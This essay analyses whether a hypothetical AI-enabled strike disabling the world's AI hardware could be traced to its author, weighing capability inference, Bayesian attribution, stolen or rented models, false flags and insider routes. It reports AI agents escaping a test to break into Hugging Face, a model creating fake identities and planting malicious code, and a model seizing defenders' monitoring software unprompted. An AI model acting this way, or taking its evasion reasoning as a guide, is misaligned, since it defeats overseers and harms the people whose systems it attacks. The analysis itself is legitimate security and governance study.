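# Whether an attack that disabled the world's AI hardware would reveal who carried it out

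## A strike on the world's AI hardware and the question of who did it

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Some of its writers have discussed a hypothetical attack that would disable AI hardware worldwide, so that nobody could go on to build a dangerous system. AI hardware, also called compute, means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI models, and the data centres that house them. The attacker in these discussions is usually a small group that has built a very capable AI before almost anyone else and uses it to carry out the strike. The debate has mostly been about whether such an attack could work and whether anyone should ever attempt it, with much less attention to whether the attacker could stay anonymous.

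### Why chips are the target

The best-known AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed for drawing video-game images. A GPU does a very large number of simple calculations at once, and large AI models consist almost entirely of such calculations. Developers train a model with a fairly short program that gradually adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model behaves more or less the way they want. Training the largest models occupies enormous clusters of chips for weeks or months. The finished model needs chips too, because every answer it produces takes more calculation. A laboratory that lost its hardware would still have its staff, its research papers and the files that hold the trained numbers, but it could not train a successor or run its existing models at any scale.

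AI's other inputs are easier to replace than chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, made this argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an April 2026 essay. He wrote that there is plenty of land for data centres. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it would have bought, and if one researcher dropped out, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. He argued that chips are the bottleneck because developers want more of them than the chipmaker Nvidia has to sell.

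States have their own reasons to care about chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compared them with uranium in the nuclear age, when a state that secured uranium could enforce rules on everyone else. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.) They expect AI agents to do a growing share of human work, so a country's supply of chips would limit how much labour it had available. An attack that destroyed those chips would therefore deprive governments of a substantial source of labour, as well as chatbots.

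Disabling AI chips would not completely block AI development. When Yudkowsky's readers discussed the idea in 2021, one of them pointed out that ordinary processors can do a lot of the same work, and that chip designers would study what the attack had targeted and build something it would not affect. The reply was that anyone able to carry out the first strike could also make the follow-up moves. That seems right, but a series of actions would give investigators more to examine than a single strike.

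### Pivotal acts and the machines that melt GPUs

An action of this kind is usually called a pivotal act. The formal definition is broader, covering any action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats that definition and objects that most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* uses the term in a sense closer to common usage, for a single large act that moves humanity off a dangerous path and onto a safer one. The sense relevant to a strike on hardware is narrower still. It is one action, usually carried out with advanced AI, that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

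The standard example comes from a long text conversation in September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was the more hopeful of the two, as he said himself. Yudkowsky described what he expected to happen after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In the best case, with many other social difficulties already solved, only a very few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have code that would destroy the world if someone turned its intelligence up far enough. He thought one of the first few actors would therefore have to use that period to do something that stopped everyone else from getting AGI. This act would have to require AGI, because Yudkowsky knew of nothing people could do today that would work.

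His example was to build self-replicating nanomachines that work in the open air and use them only to melt all GPUs. In the same message he said that this was the wrong act to choose, because machines in the open world would run into endless complications, and each would require more work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend. He had a different act in mind that he thought would be easier to align, but he did not name it. He used melting GPUs to convey "the requisite power level" and how far any sufficient act would be from what is politically acceptable. He could also tell anyone who was outraged by the example that he did not plan to do it.

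Two months later he called burning all the GPUs "an unrealistic pivotal act" and said that this was why he talked about it. One reader said that burning them would be an act of war, and asked who would be reassured to hear that the real plan was something else just as extreme. Another reader was reassured, saying that naming a substitute for the real plan marks the discussion as theoretical.

Identifying the attacker depends on whether any method of disabling the world's AI hardware takes a level of ability that only a few actors have. The nanomachines in Yudkowsky's example are a stand-in for such a method, so readers don't need to believe in them. In his scenario, few actors have the ability because the attack happens when only a very few have AGI.

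Some people in the same community have criticized the idea. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* describes acquaintances who hold, sometimes jokingly, that the best way to reduce the risk is for one team with a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. The post argues that their reasoning is flawed and that the conclusion harms the institutions that adopt it. Its sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends spreading the change of course over many people and institutions, which requires more coordination but involves less extreme risk-taking. Such a process would presumably have no hidden author to identify.

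In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky publicly proposes a treaty rather than a secret strike. The treaty would keep all the expensive specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He argues that unlawful violence would not work, because a ban has to hold everywhere and an attack on one company or site leaves all the others running.

### Who would seize the team

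In November 2021, in a discussion on LessWrong, Yudkowsky described a stronger version of the example. The machines would melt the GPU farms and then keep anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. He wrote that this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". A commenter asked whether he expected a major government, or a coalition of governments, to be backing the team that did this. The commenter predicted that without such backing, the nearest authority would arrest the team and confiscate its AI as soon as it acted, and would force the team to turn the AI to other goals.

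In the commenter's scenario, GPUs melt on every continent and some police force or army already knows which building to surround. This seems to assume that attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an act and who ordered it, takes no time. The commenter gave no argument for this assumption and may not have noticed making it.

Yudkowsky did not challenge the assumption. He could have answered that nobody would know whom to arrest, and he said nothing of the kind. He repeated that the example was unrealistic, added that machines able to do this could probably melt other things too, and then conceded the social problem. He did not see how the world would get into such a position in any realistic way, even if somebody had solved alignment. The least implausible route he could think of was for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to form a siloed team, or to make an emergency pact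 with the government of Singapore. He did not expect any of the current owners of the big AI laboratories, or their local governments, to go along knowingly with a deliberate pivotal act. (He did expect them to keep turning up the power of an AI until it destroyed the world, so long as it did not look as if anyone was doing it on purpose.)

This answer has a consequence for authorship that he did not draw. If the owners and the government would both refuse, the team must hide its preparations from the company that pays for its chips and employs its colleagues, and from the security services of the state with jurisdiction over that company. After the strike, that state would be a natural suspect even though it had never approved the operation. Foreign governments might correctly identify the laboratory but wrongly conclude that the state gave the order.

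The commenter was not satisfied with Singapore, arguing that many major governments would be tempted to seize the AI and its team from a small government. The small government would also face tremendous legal and diplomatic pressure for destroying so much of other people's property. The commenter again assumed that everyone would know Singapore was responsible. A participant in a related discussion stated that assumption as a condition, saying that if law enforcement identified and jailed the attackers, the attackers would lose control of machines that were still destroying GPUs. The same participant saw no reason why anyone in Iceland could get away with it unless the American military had no response to the machines.

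Much depends on whether the attacker stays unidentified. The people involved would risk arrest, since the strike would be a crime almost everywhere. Their country would risk retaliation, though a government that wants to retaliate needs a target it believes in. Seizure is a risk less familiar from other kinds of attack. Unlike a bomb, the AI that planned the strike would probably still exist afterward, on hardware its owners had spared, and might be the only advanced AI still running anywhere. Every government that knew where it was would have a reason to take it, and another reason to destroy it before somebody else took it. An attacker who stayed unknown for even a few months could use that time for whatever the strike was meant to make time for.

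### Covert, unacknowledged and claimed acts

Staying unknown can mean several things, which the forum discussions conflated. An act is covert if its sponsor intends to remain unidentified. It is unacknowledged if most observers know or strongly suspect who the sponsor is, but the sponsor never admits it. A sponsor may also claim the act openly, either by threatening it beforehand or by admitting it afterwards. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was a covert operation that became an unacknowledged one. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

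A government can still benefit from not acknowledging an attack, because a rival that would rather not fight can then choose to ignore it. A private team benefits much less from staying silent, since the police can surround its building without a confession.

An attacker might also have reason to claim the act. Yudkowsky's phrase "pending an unlock" implies that somebody holds the key and could one day lift the ban. Governments that wanted their chips back would look for that person or group, and an attacker who wanted to bargain or set conditions would have to come forward or find a way to negotiate anonymously. Under his treaty proposal, force would be used openly. If a country stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, the signatories would tell it to shut the site down, and if diplomacy failed they would destroy it with conventional weapons. He wants that force to be "predictable,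 predicted, avoidable, and avoided", which only makes sense if everybody knows in advance who would use it.

### Sabotage between states

Governments, unlike the imagined team, already have intelligence services and armies for this kind of work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known account of how governments might use them against one another's AI projects, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it finishes, and each state, knowing this, should hesitate to start.

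They arrange the possible sabotage as an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages or breaking into its employees' phones. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers make GPUs fail more often than they should. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them come above that, followed by physical strikes on the same targets. The top rung is broader hostilities, which in their example include a large-scale attack on many data centres and threats against assets unrelated to AI. A strike on all the world's AI hardware belongs on the top rung or above it, even if no missiles are used.

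Smaller acts of sabotage are easier to hide than a strike on the world's AI hardware. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, so the owners of a sabotaged run may blame bad luck or their own engineers and never learn that they were attacked. Nobody would mistake the loss of every large cluster in the world for a run of faulty parts. The attacker could hope to hide only its identity, which every government would be trying to discover.

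The word "overt" on this ladder describes the damage, though, not the sponsor. A cyberattack that visibly wrecks a cooling system is overt even if nobody claims it, and a state could in principle escalate a long way up the ladder while denying everything. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. A victim would then know which states were willing to sabotage, but not which of them had done it, and the victim of a worldwide strike would have to consider private developers as suspects too.

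The claim under test is that only a leading AI developer or its host state could disable AI hardware everywhere. A leading AI developer here means a company whose best model is at or near the most capable in existence. If the claim is true, the attack itself would reveal who carried it out, even if they refused to confess.

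## The inference from capability to culprit, step by step

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction from forum discussions of pivotal acts and academic work on attribution.

1. Disabling the world's AI hardware takes some ability, X.
2. Only a few actors have X.
3. Investigators can tell that the attacker used X.
4. Investigators know which actors have X.

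Therefore investigators know that the attacker is one of those few actors.

In a capability inference, investigators reason from what an attack required to who could have carried it out. The result is a suspect set, which contains every actor who could have done it given what investigators know.

If disabling the world's AI hardware requires a capability that only a few actors have, the attacker is one of those few, whether or not investigators can work that out. How much they need to learn to do so depends on the range of possible methods. If every method requires the capability, they hardly need to examine anything, because the worldwide failure already shows that the attacker had it. If an ordinary attacker could use even one method, investigators must establish how the attack worked before they can infer anything from it about who was responsible. Yudkowsky's example of GPU-melting machines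 makes this step easy to overlook because it involves a single method that almost nobody could carry out.

The word "have" is also ambiguous. A company that built a powerful model has its abilities. For the purposes of an attack, so does a spy who copied the model, a customer who rents it, or a minister who can give the company orders.

### Where ability fits in an investigation

Professional investigators treat an attacker's abilities as one clue among many. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), which draws on interviews with people who do this work, divides it into three levels. On the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in, what the code did, and which servers it contacted. On the operational level, they test competing explanations of what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker would run it. On the strategic level, senior officials and analysts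 ask who was responsible, why they did it, and how to respond. An investigation can start on any level and move back and forth. Certainty tends to fall from the technical level to the strategic, since a log file can establish how an intruder got in but rarely reveals a motive.

Rid and Buchanan place ability on the operational level, and their main example is Stuxnet. Its makers needed precise technical details of Iran's centrifuges and of the drives that controlled their speed. They used four or five zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), which was unprecedented. They also wrote the first known rootkit, a tool for hiding malicious code, for the small computers that run industrial machinery. To test the attack, they would have needed centrifuges of the same model, which are expensive and hard to get. These features "drastically limited the number of possible perpetrators", because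 probably no private group and few governments could have run the tests.

That is a capability inference, and it seems to have been a good one. But Stuxnet's investigators could also consider its target, one country's uranium plant, which few governments had a strong reason to sabotage. Rid and Buchanan note that the geopolitical context can shorten the list of suspects a lot when an attack is unclaimed and narrowly targeted. A strike on everybody's chips would have no particular victim, so investigators would have to rely more on who was capable of it.

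Rid and Buchanan argue that more sophisticated attackers take longer to identify, and most of the convincing public evidence they found came from carelessness. The operator of the drug market Silk Road, for example, advertised it under a username he had once used in a post that gave his real name. An AI capable of disabling the world's chips would presumably make fewer such mistakes. Inferring the culprit from capability could therefore leave investigators with a very short list of suspects and almost no evidence for choosing between them.

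Investigators would at least have plenty of resources. Rid and Buchanan expect governments to spend more on an investigation when the damage is greater, and few attacks could do more damage than this one. But investigators would be short of time, because governments would want to locate the attackers within days. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can outpace attribution.

### Knowing who has the ability

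The weakest premise may be that investigators know who has the capability. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Until that week, outsiders could only have guessed which companies could do this.

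The US government could have named both, so if somebody had exploited the weaknesses in the meantime, it would have started its investigation with two names that the Chinese government did not have. The same difference in knowledge could arise after a strike on AI hardware. It would be harder to resolve, because the government with the best list of possible culprits would also have jurisdiction over the companies on it. That government might prefer not to share the list, and other governments might not believe it if it did.

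The announcement also matters for the premise that only a few actors have X. Two companies are still only a few, but they developed the same kind of ability separately and at about the same time. An investigator who knew about one and assumed it was the only one would have been wrong.

Even when people know that a model exists, they can disagree about how rare its abilities are. In June 2026 Anthropic was tightly limiting access to its Mythos models because of fears about hacking. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, who told a hearing that the tool broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner attributed this claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The story also quotes a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts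 and executives called the models "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work.

Both could be right, since a model can be alarming without being the only one of its kind. The people who wrote the letter also wanted the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, which gave them a reason to play down how special the models were. And finding flaws in software falls far short of disabling every large cluster on Earth. Still, a government that said only one company could have carried out the attack should expect experts to disagree. How far ahead the leader is at any moment has to be measured.

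### Rented, copied and stolen models

An attacker can use an ability it could never have developed itself, most easily by renting a model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code with an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies. An investigator who correctly identified the models and blamed their makers would have been wrong in both cases.

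Renting a model does leave a record. The victim sees what the AI agent does, and the company hosting the model logs every request and the account that made it, but neither alone can link the agent's actions to an account. Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asking the company to search its logs for that content within a narrow time window. They assume the company is honest, and they exclude agents that run entirely on the attacker's own machines. A leading developer attacking the world's chips with its own unreleased model would violate both conditions.

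Rivals can also copy abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. Some of the requests went through a gray market of proxy services, which made them harder to trace. But distillation requires access to a model's answers, so a developer that kept its best model in-house would be fairly safe from it.

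An outsider who wanted that model would have to steal its weights. Theft would weaken the inference from capability to culprit the most, because the thief would have X itself rather than the approximation that distillation produces, and the developer might not know about the theft. The thief would also need enough chips to run the model, which rules out most criminals but none of the major powers.

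### Methods nobody recognises

The premise that investigators can tell the attacker used X assumes that they understand the evidence. If an AI had devised a method that no human expert had considered, the experts might not be able to work out what it required. They might conclude that anything so baffling must be the work of an AI. That would be a reasonable guess, but an exotic weapon that a state had developed in secret by ordinary means could baffle them just as much.

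An attacker could also destroy the chips gradually and hope that their owners blamed ordinary wear. Rid and Buchanan describe how Stuxnet stressed centrifuge parts over months, if not years, until they broke. Researchers discovered the main version in July 2010 and later found earlier versions dating back to November 2005. A slow attack on AI chips would not suit an attacker who wanted to stop AI development, because the owners would keep replacing the chips and their projects would continue.

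A false flag, meaning planted evidence that implicates someone else, is getting easier to produce. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate each of five well-known state hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea. They ran 20 experiments against AI defenders on two practice networks, one business and one military. The model compromised the business network in all ten attempts and failed in all ten on the military network. In its successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the techniques it used appeared in the public profile of the group it was imitating.

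Balassone and colleagues argue that analysts could plausibly mistake such an attack for the real group's work. But their percentages measure overlap between lists of techniques, and hacking groups share many tools, so an analyst with other evidence might not be fooled. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the model also took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to send commands, though none of the five profiles included instructions to do so.

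High ability is harder to fake than style, because an attacker can't demonstrate a skill it lacks. If investigators establish that an attack took a rare ability, then some person or model involved had that ability. But a skilled attacker can pretend to be clumsy, so a leading developer that wanted to stay hidden would have good reason to choose the crudest method that would still work.

### An illustrative calculation

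Each of these failures is possible without being certain, so it makes sense to treat the inference as a matter of probability. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. Start with how likely each explanation seemed before some piece of evidence came in. Multiply that by how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Then scale the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, for competing explanations H₁, H₂ and so on, and evidence E:

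P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ [P(E | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ)]

Suppose AI hardware has failed all over the world, and investigators then find signs of an ability beyond any publicly known AI system. That finding is E. The numbers in this table illustrate how the reasoning works and are not estimates.

| Explanation | Probability before E | Probability of E if true | Probability after E | After E, if the rival may hold a stolen copy |
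|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer, acting deliberately | 0.10 | 0.5 | 36.6% | 22.3% |
| Leading developer's AI, acting unbidden | 0.10 | 0.5 | 36.6% | 22.3% |
| Second developer | 0.15 | 0.1 | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Rival state | 0.35 | 0.05 (0.3 in the last column) | 12.8% | 46.9% |
| Supplier or insider | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Accident | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The rival state starts as the most likely culprit because it has the resources and an obvious reason to want the leader's chips gone. But a rival would probably have used missiles, agents or familiar kinds of malware, so E would be much more surprising if the rival were responsible than if the leader were. The leader gets 0.5 rather than something near 1 because it might have used a cruder method to disguise itself. Multiplying across the leader's row gives 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. The products for all six rows add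 up to 0.1366, so the probability that the leader was responsible is 0.05 / 0.1366, or about 37%.

Together, the two rows for the leading developer rise from 20% to about 73%. This large increase from one piece of evidence supports only part of the original claim, because the probability that the developer did it on purpose is still only about 37%. E can't favour a deliberate attack over a loss of control, however strong it is, because the developer's AI would have the same ability in both cases.

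The last column changes only the likelihood of E in the rival's row, which rises from 0.05 to 0.3 if the rival might hold a stolen copy of the leader's model. The leader's combined share then falls to about 45% and the rival's rises to about 47%. The inference therefore depends heavily on how well the leader guards its model, and a developer with a reputation for poor security would find it easier to deny responsibility.

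Different governments would also get different answers from the same evidence. The rival's leaders know whether they ordered the attack. If they didn't, and they trust their own agencies, they can cross out their own row. The remaining figures in the last column then give a probability of about 84% that the leading developer was responsible. A neutral country, which can't check the rival's denial, would still put that probability at 45%. The rival might then be certain that the leading developer did it, while everyone else considered this unproven.

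Bias would widen the gap. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts and managers may let their expectations shape how they read the evidence. In a Bayesian calculation, those expectations enter as prior probabilities, which can affect the result as much as the evidence does.

### The tool, its user and whoever gave the order

The table should include the possibility that an AI acted without being told to. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports on an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Anthropic had built the model, and the Institute was running it. An investigator who traced the malicious code to Mythos 5 would have identified the tool correctly, but would still have had to find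 out who was using it and whether anyone had intended the harm.

Chocron and colleagues describe a similar gap in this year's intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and broken in. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the source became clear only when its investigation connected with a separate one at OpenAI. That worked because both companies were investigating in good faith. A developer whose AI had just disabled the world's chips might be less forthcoming and might not know for some time what its AI had done.

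Governments can also distance themselves from an attack by delegating it to private hackers. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, points out that inferring the type of attacker from its capability misses governments that do this. In his model, delegation is most attractive when the hackers are both skilled and sympathetic to the government's aims, because the government then only needs to refrain from prosecuting them. The more direct help a government gives, the easier it is to hold responsible.

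A leading AI developer would certainly be skilled enough, but it is much less clear whether it would be sympathetic to its government. The Associated Press reported growing tensions between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June 2026, when the administration ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers to comply, but said the concern behind the order did not warrant it. A foreign government that traced a strike to an American lab should therefore be slow to assume that Washington had ordered it.

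Investigators may also narrow the suspects to a short list without identifying the culprit. In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, a study of a January 2022 cyberattack on Ukrainian government bodies, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) found strong evidence for one unit of Russia's military intelligence service, but also technical indicators that overlapped with those of another unit. This ambiguity was harmless for most political purposes because both units answer to the same government. It could matter more after a strike on AI hardware, where the last two suspects might be an American company and the Chinese state.

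### Whose hardware survived

Several suspects may have had the ability to carry out the attack, so investigators would also consider motive, opportunity and how each suspect behaved before and after it. Motive would not narrow the list much, because rival states and people who feared AI would both have one. Canfil warns that relying on motive produces false positives, because motives are as common as means in cyberspace. He recommends looking for suspects who had all of means, motive and opportunity.

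How an attacker limits damage can reveal something about its aims. Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism and cybersecurity official whom Rid and Buchanan quote, thought that Stuxnet felt like the work of "a team of Washington lawyers" because it checked its targets so carefully before doing damage. A strike that destroyed AI clusters while sparing hospitals and power stations would suggest an attacker who wanted to stop AI without harming anyone, but it would also suit a state that wanted to avoid a war.

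A stronger clue would be whose chips still worked. If every large cluster in the world failed except those of one company, customers could see which AI services still worked, and people would suspect that company immediately, even without understanding how the attack was done. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that this pattern is ten times as likely if the leader or its AI was responsible as it is under any other explanation. In the version of the example with a possible stolen copy, the leader's share of the probability would rise from about 45% to about 89%. This evidence would still not show whether the leader ordered the attack or its AI acted on its own, since the AI would need hardware to run on in either case.

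The attacker could avoid this by destroying its own chips too, but a private developer that did so would lose its business and the AI that had carried out the strike. Without that AI, it would lack the means to stop other people from rebuilding, to negotiate, or to defend itself against retaliation. If the plan was to gain time to make AI safe, the team would have to do that work without its best tool.

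The attacker could spare some other companies' clusters as cover, but this would leave others able to build the dangerous systems that the strike was supposed to prevent. It could also destroy most of its own hardware and keep a hidden reserve, but the reserve would need a building, electricity and staff who kept quiet. If anyone found it, the discovery would come close to proving who carried out the attack.

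A leading developer's hardware could also survive for innocent reasons. The developer might have the best security, use unusual chips, or have taken some of its machines offline for repairs. A rival could also frame the developer by sparing its hardware. That seems unlikely, because the rival would leave its strongest competitor with the only working AI in the world. But it might be tempted if it expected other governments to seize or bomb the surviving hardware.

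The culprit is harder to infer if the attack destroys everyone's AI hardware. Such an attack would hurt the leader most and a laggard least, so suspicion would normally fall on someone with few chips to lose. But a leader willing to sacrifice its own hardware could exploit that assumption.

Preparation is another clue, and the cryptography discoveries are a recent example. On December 2, 2026, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI, urged everyone to move faster to encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Their statement, which Anthropic published as *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), gave no reason for the hurry. An attentive reader might have guessed that somebody had found a weakness, but with eight signatures it would have been hard to tell who. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their findings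 and said they had brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Preparations for a strike on AI hardware might include stockpiling an unusual type of chip, disconnecting a data centre or moving key staff abroad. Investigators could look for these afterwards in purchase records, satellite images and travel data. According to Rid and Buchanan, American officials investigating Moonlight Maze, a Russian spying campaign discovered in 1998, similarly searched old overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. Preparations would be ambiguous if many companies had made them, or if a company had made them because it feared being attacked. They would be much harder to explain away if only one developer had made them, shortly before everyone else's chips failed.

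## Ways the hardware could be disabled and who could use each

Stockpiled chips and a disconnected data centre would count against a developer only if a developer was already a likely attacker. That suspicion rests on the premise that few actors can disable the world's AI hardware, but an attacker may not need any rare ability. An employee of a company that supplies the machines may be able to reach them, and so can somebody with enough missiles. The list of suspects depends on which of these methods would work against all the hardware at once.

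### What "worldwide" demands

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

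An attack that missed only the Chinese hardware would leave about as much computing power as the biggest AI data centre in the world has today, and somebody could presumably use it to train the kind of system the attacker was afraid of. If 5 million H100s is a quarter of the world's total, the Chinese share of 5% is about a million. The AI data centre with the most computing power is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts one Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, so Colossus 2 must have a little over a million.

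The chips also come in several families. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design the vast majority of them. Voronoi's *Ranked* charts the computing power that these five shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia had 65.5% of the total, Google about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. The families differ in design and software, so a weakness in Nvidia's chips may not exist in Google's or Huawei's.

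The largest sites are easy to find. The top three in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are all in the United States: a site that Anthropic and Amazon share at New Carlisle, Indiana (about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average), Colossus 2 (946) and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas (824). The rest are harder to find. In September 2026, Epoch AI's public database, compiled from satellite images, permits and company announcements, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power between them. An intelligence service would surely find more, but smugglers try to hide their chips, and by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they moved over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024.

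Many AI chips are not in a working data centre, and a hacker can't reach a chip that is still in its box. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI roughly estimated that only 12 to 16 million were running. The other 4 to 8 million were in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished data halls. These figures exclude chips that Nvidia and others had made but not yet sold, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

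An attacker who spared the factories would have to strike again fairly soon, and keep doing so, because new chips would replace the disabled ones. The five designers on Voronoi's chart shipped the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s in one quarter. At that rate, they would replace the whole stock of 20 million in a little over a year. The first million would leave the factories in about three weeks, though owners would need weeks or months more to install them. The ratio of sales to stock seems to have barely changed since that quarter, because annual sales and the total stock have both been growing about two and a half times a year, according to the headline figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

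It is uncertain how long various actors would take to produce AI chips or build a data centre from different starting points. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists this among its unanswered questions.

### Remote attack on software

Any state with a serious hacking service can break into a data centre, and so can some criminals. Breaking into nearly all of them in a short time is harder, because the owners run different software on different chips and guard their data centres separately. Some government clusters have no connection to the internet. The Stuxnet worm reached an isolated plant, but its makers had prepared for that one plant. The attacker would also have to do lasting damage, or the owners would reinstall their software and carry on.

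The difficulty of a cyberattack lies mostly in the number of targets. Human hackers good enough for this work are scarce, so even a large agency has to choose among targets. A developer with a very capable model can run thousands of copies and give each a different target. If any existing kind of attack could disable the world's AI hardware quietly, it is probably a cyberattack, and an actor with the best model and plenty of chips would have the clearest advantage.

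Investigators could therefore plausibly infer who carried out a remote attack from who was capable of it, but only if the attack disabled nearly all the hardware. If every Nvidia cluster failed and Google's kept running, they would have to consider any agency that might have found a single severe flaw in Nvidia's software. The list of suspects would be much shorter if all five hardware families failed within a day, at both connected and isolated sites.

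The evidence for all this is thin. Nobody has carried out such an attack, and Barnett and Scher treat it as an open question which methods countries might use to sabotage each other's AI projects and how well those methods would work. They think the potential for sabotage is probably high at present, since training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. But they are considering a state that wants to slow down a rival's project, which is much easier than stopping everybody's.

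### A supplier's or insider's position

On July 19, 2024, a routine update to CrowdStrike's security software for Windows was faulty and caused outages around the world (CrowdStrike, *Channel File 291 Incident*, 2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. The economic and social effects were broad because many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

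CrowdStrike caused the failure by mistake, while using its permission to change software on its customers' computers. An investigator who inferred the skill of whoever caused the failure from its scale would have been badly wrong. The same inference would be wrong for a deliberate attack by someone inside such a company, who would need only a trusted position and ordinary competence.

This failure would have done little to AI hardware. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* notes that it did not affect Linux or macOS systems, and most large AI clusters run Linux. Customers also recovered quickly, with about 99% of the affected software back online by July 29, but that is weak evidence about sabotage, because a saboteur would try to make the damage last. The more important limit is that CrowdStrike could break only its own customers' Windows machines.

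Nvidia has by far the largest share of the AI hardware market, but market share doesn't show whether a chip designer or manufacturer could switch off chips after they are sold. Cloud companies have more obvious access, since they own the machines and employ the people who maintain them. The companies with the most advanced models often have less control over the hardware than the cloud companies they rent it from. OpenAI rents almost all its computing power, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic also rents almost all of its computing power, mostly from Amazon and Google.

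Most of these positions are on one side of a political divide. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates both semiconductors and cloud infrastructure as "G7+ dominant". An insider at an American company might reach Nvidia's chips in several countries, including some in China, but not the Huawei chips at Horinger, which would keep running. People would suspect whoever still had working hardware, so they could blame China for an American insider's attack.

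Investigators would probably identify the supplier of a malicious update quickly. CrowdStrike's customers learned within hours whose update had failed because the company announced it. Without an announcement, investigators would look for the supplier that the broken machines had in common. They would then examine its staff and access records, and might find that the supplier was a victim too, because an intruder had got into its systems or a government had forced it to cooperate. In either case, they would be looking for who had access, and it would not matter much who had the best AI. Google complicates this because it designs chips, owns more AI hardware than anyone else and is also a leading developer. Investigators could trace the access to Google even if its model had nothing to do with the attack.

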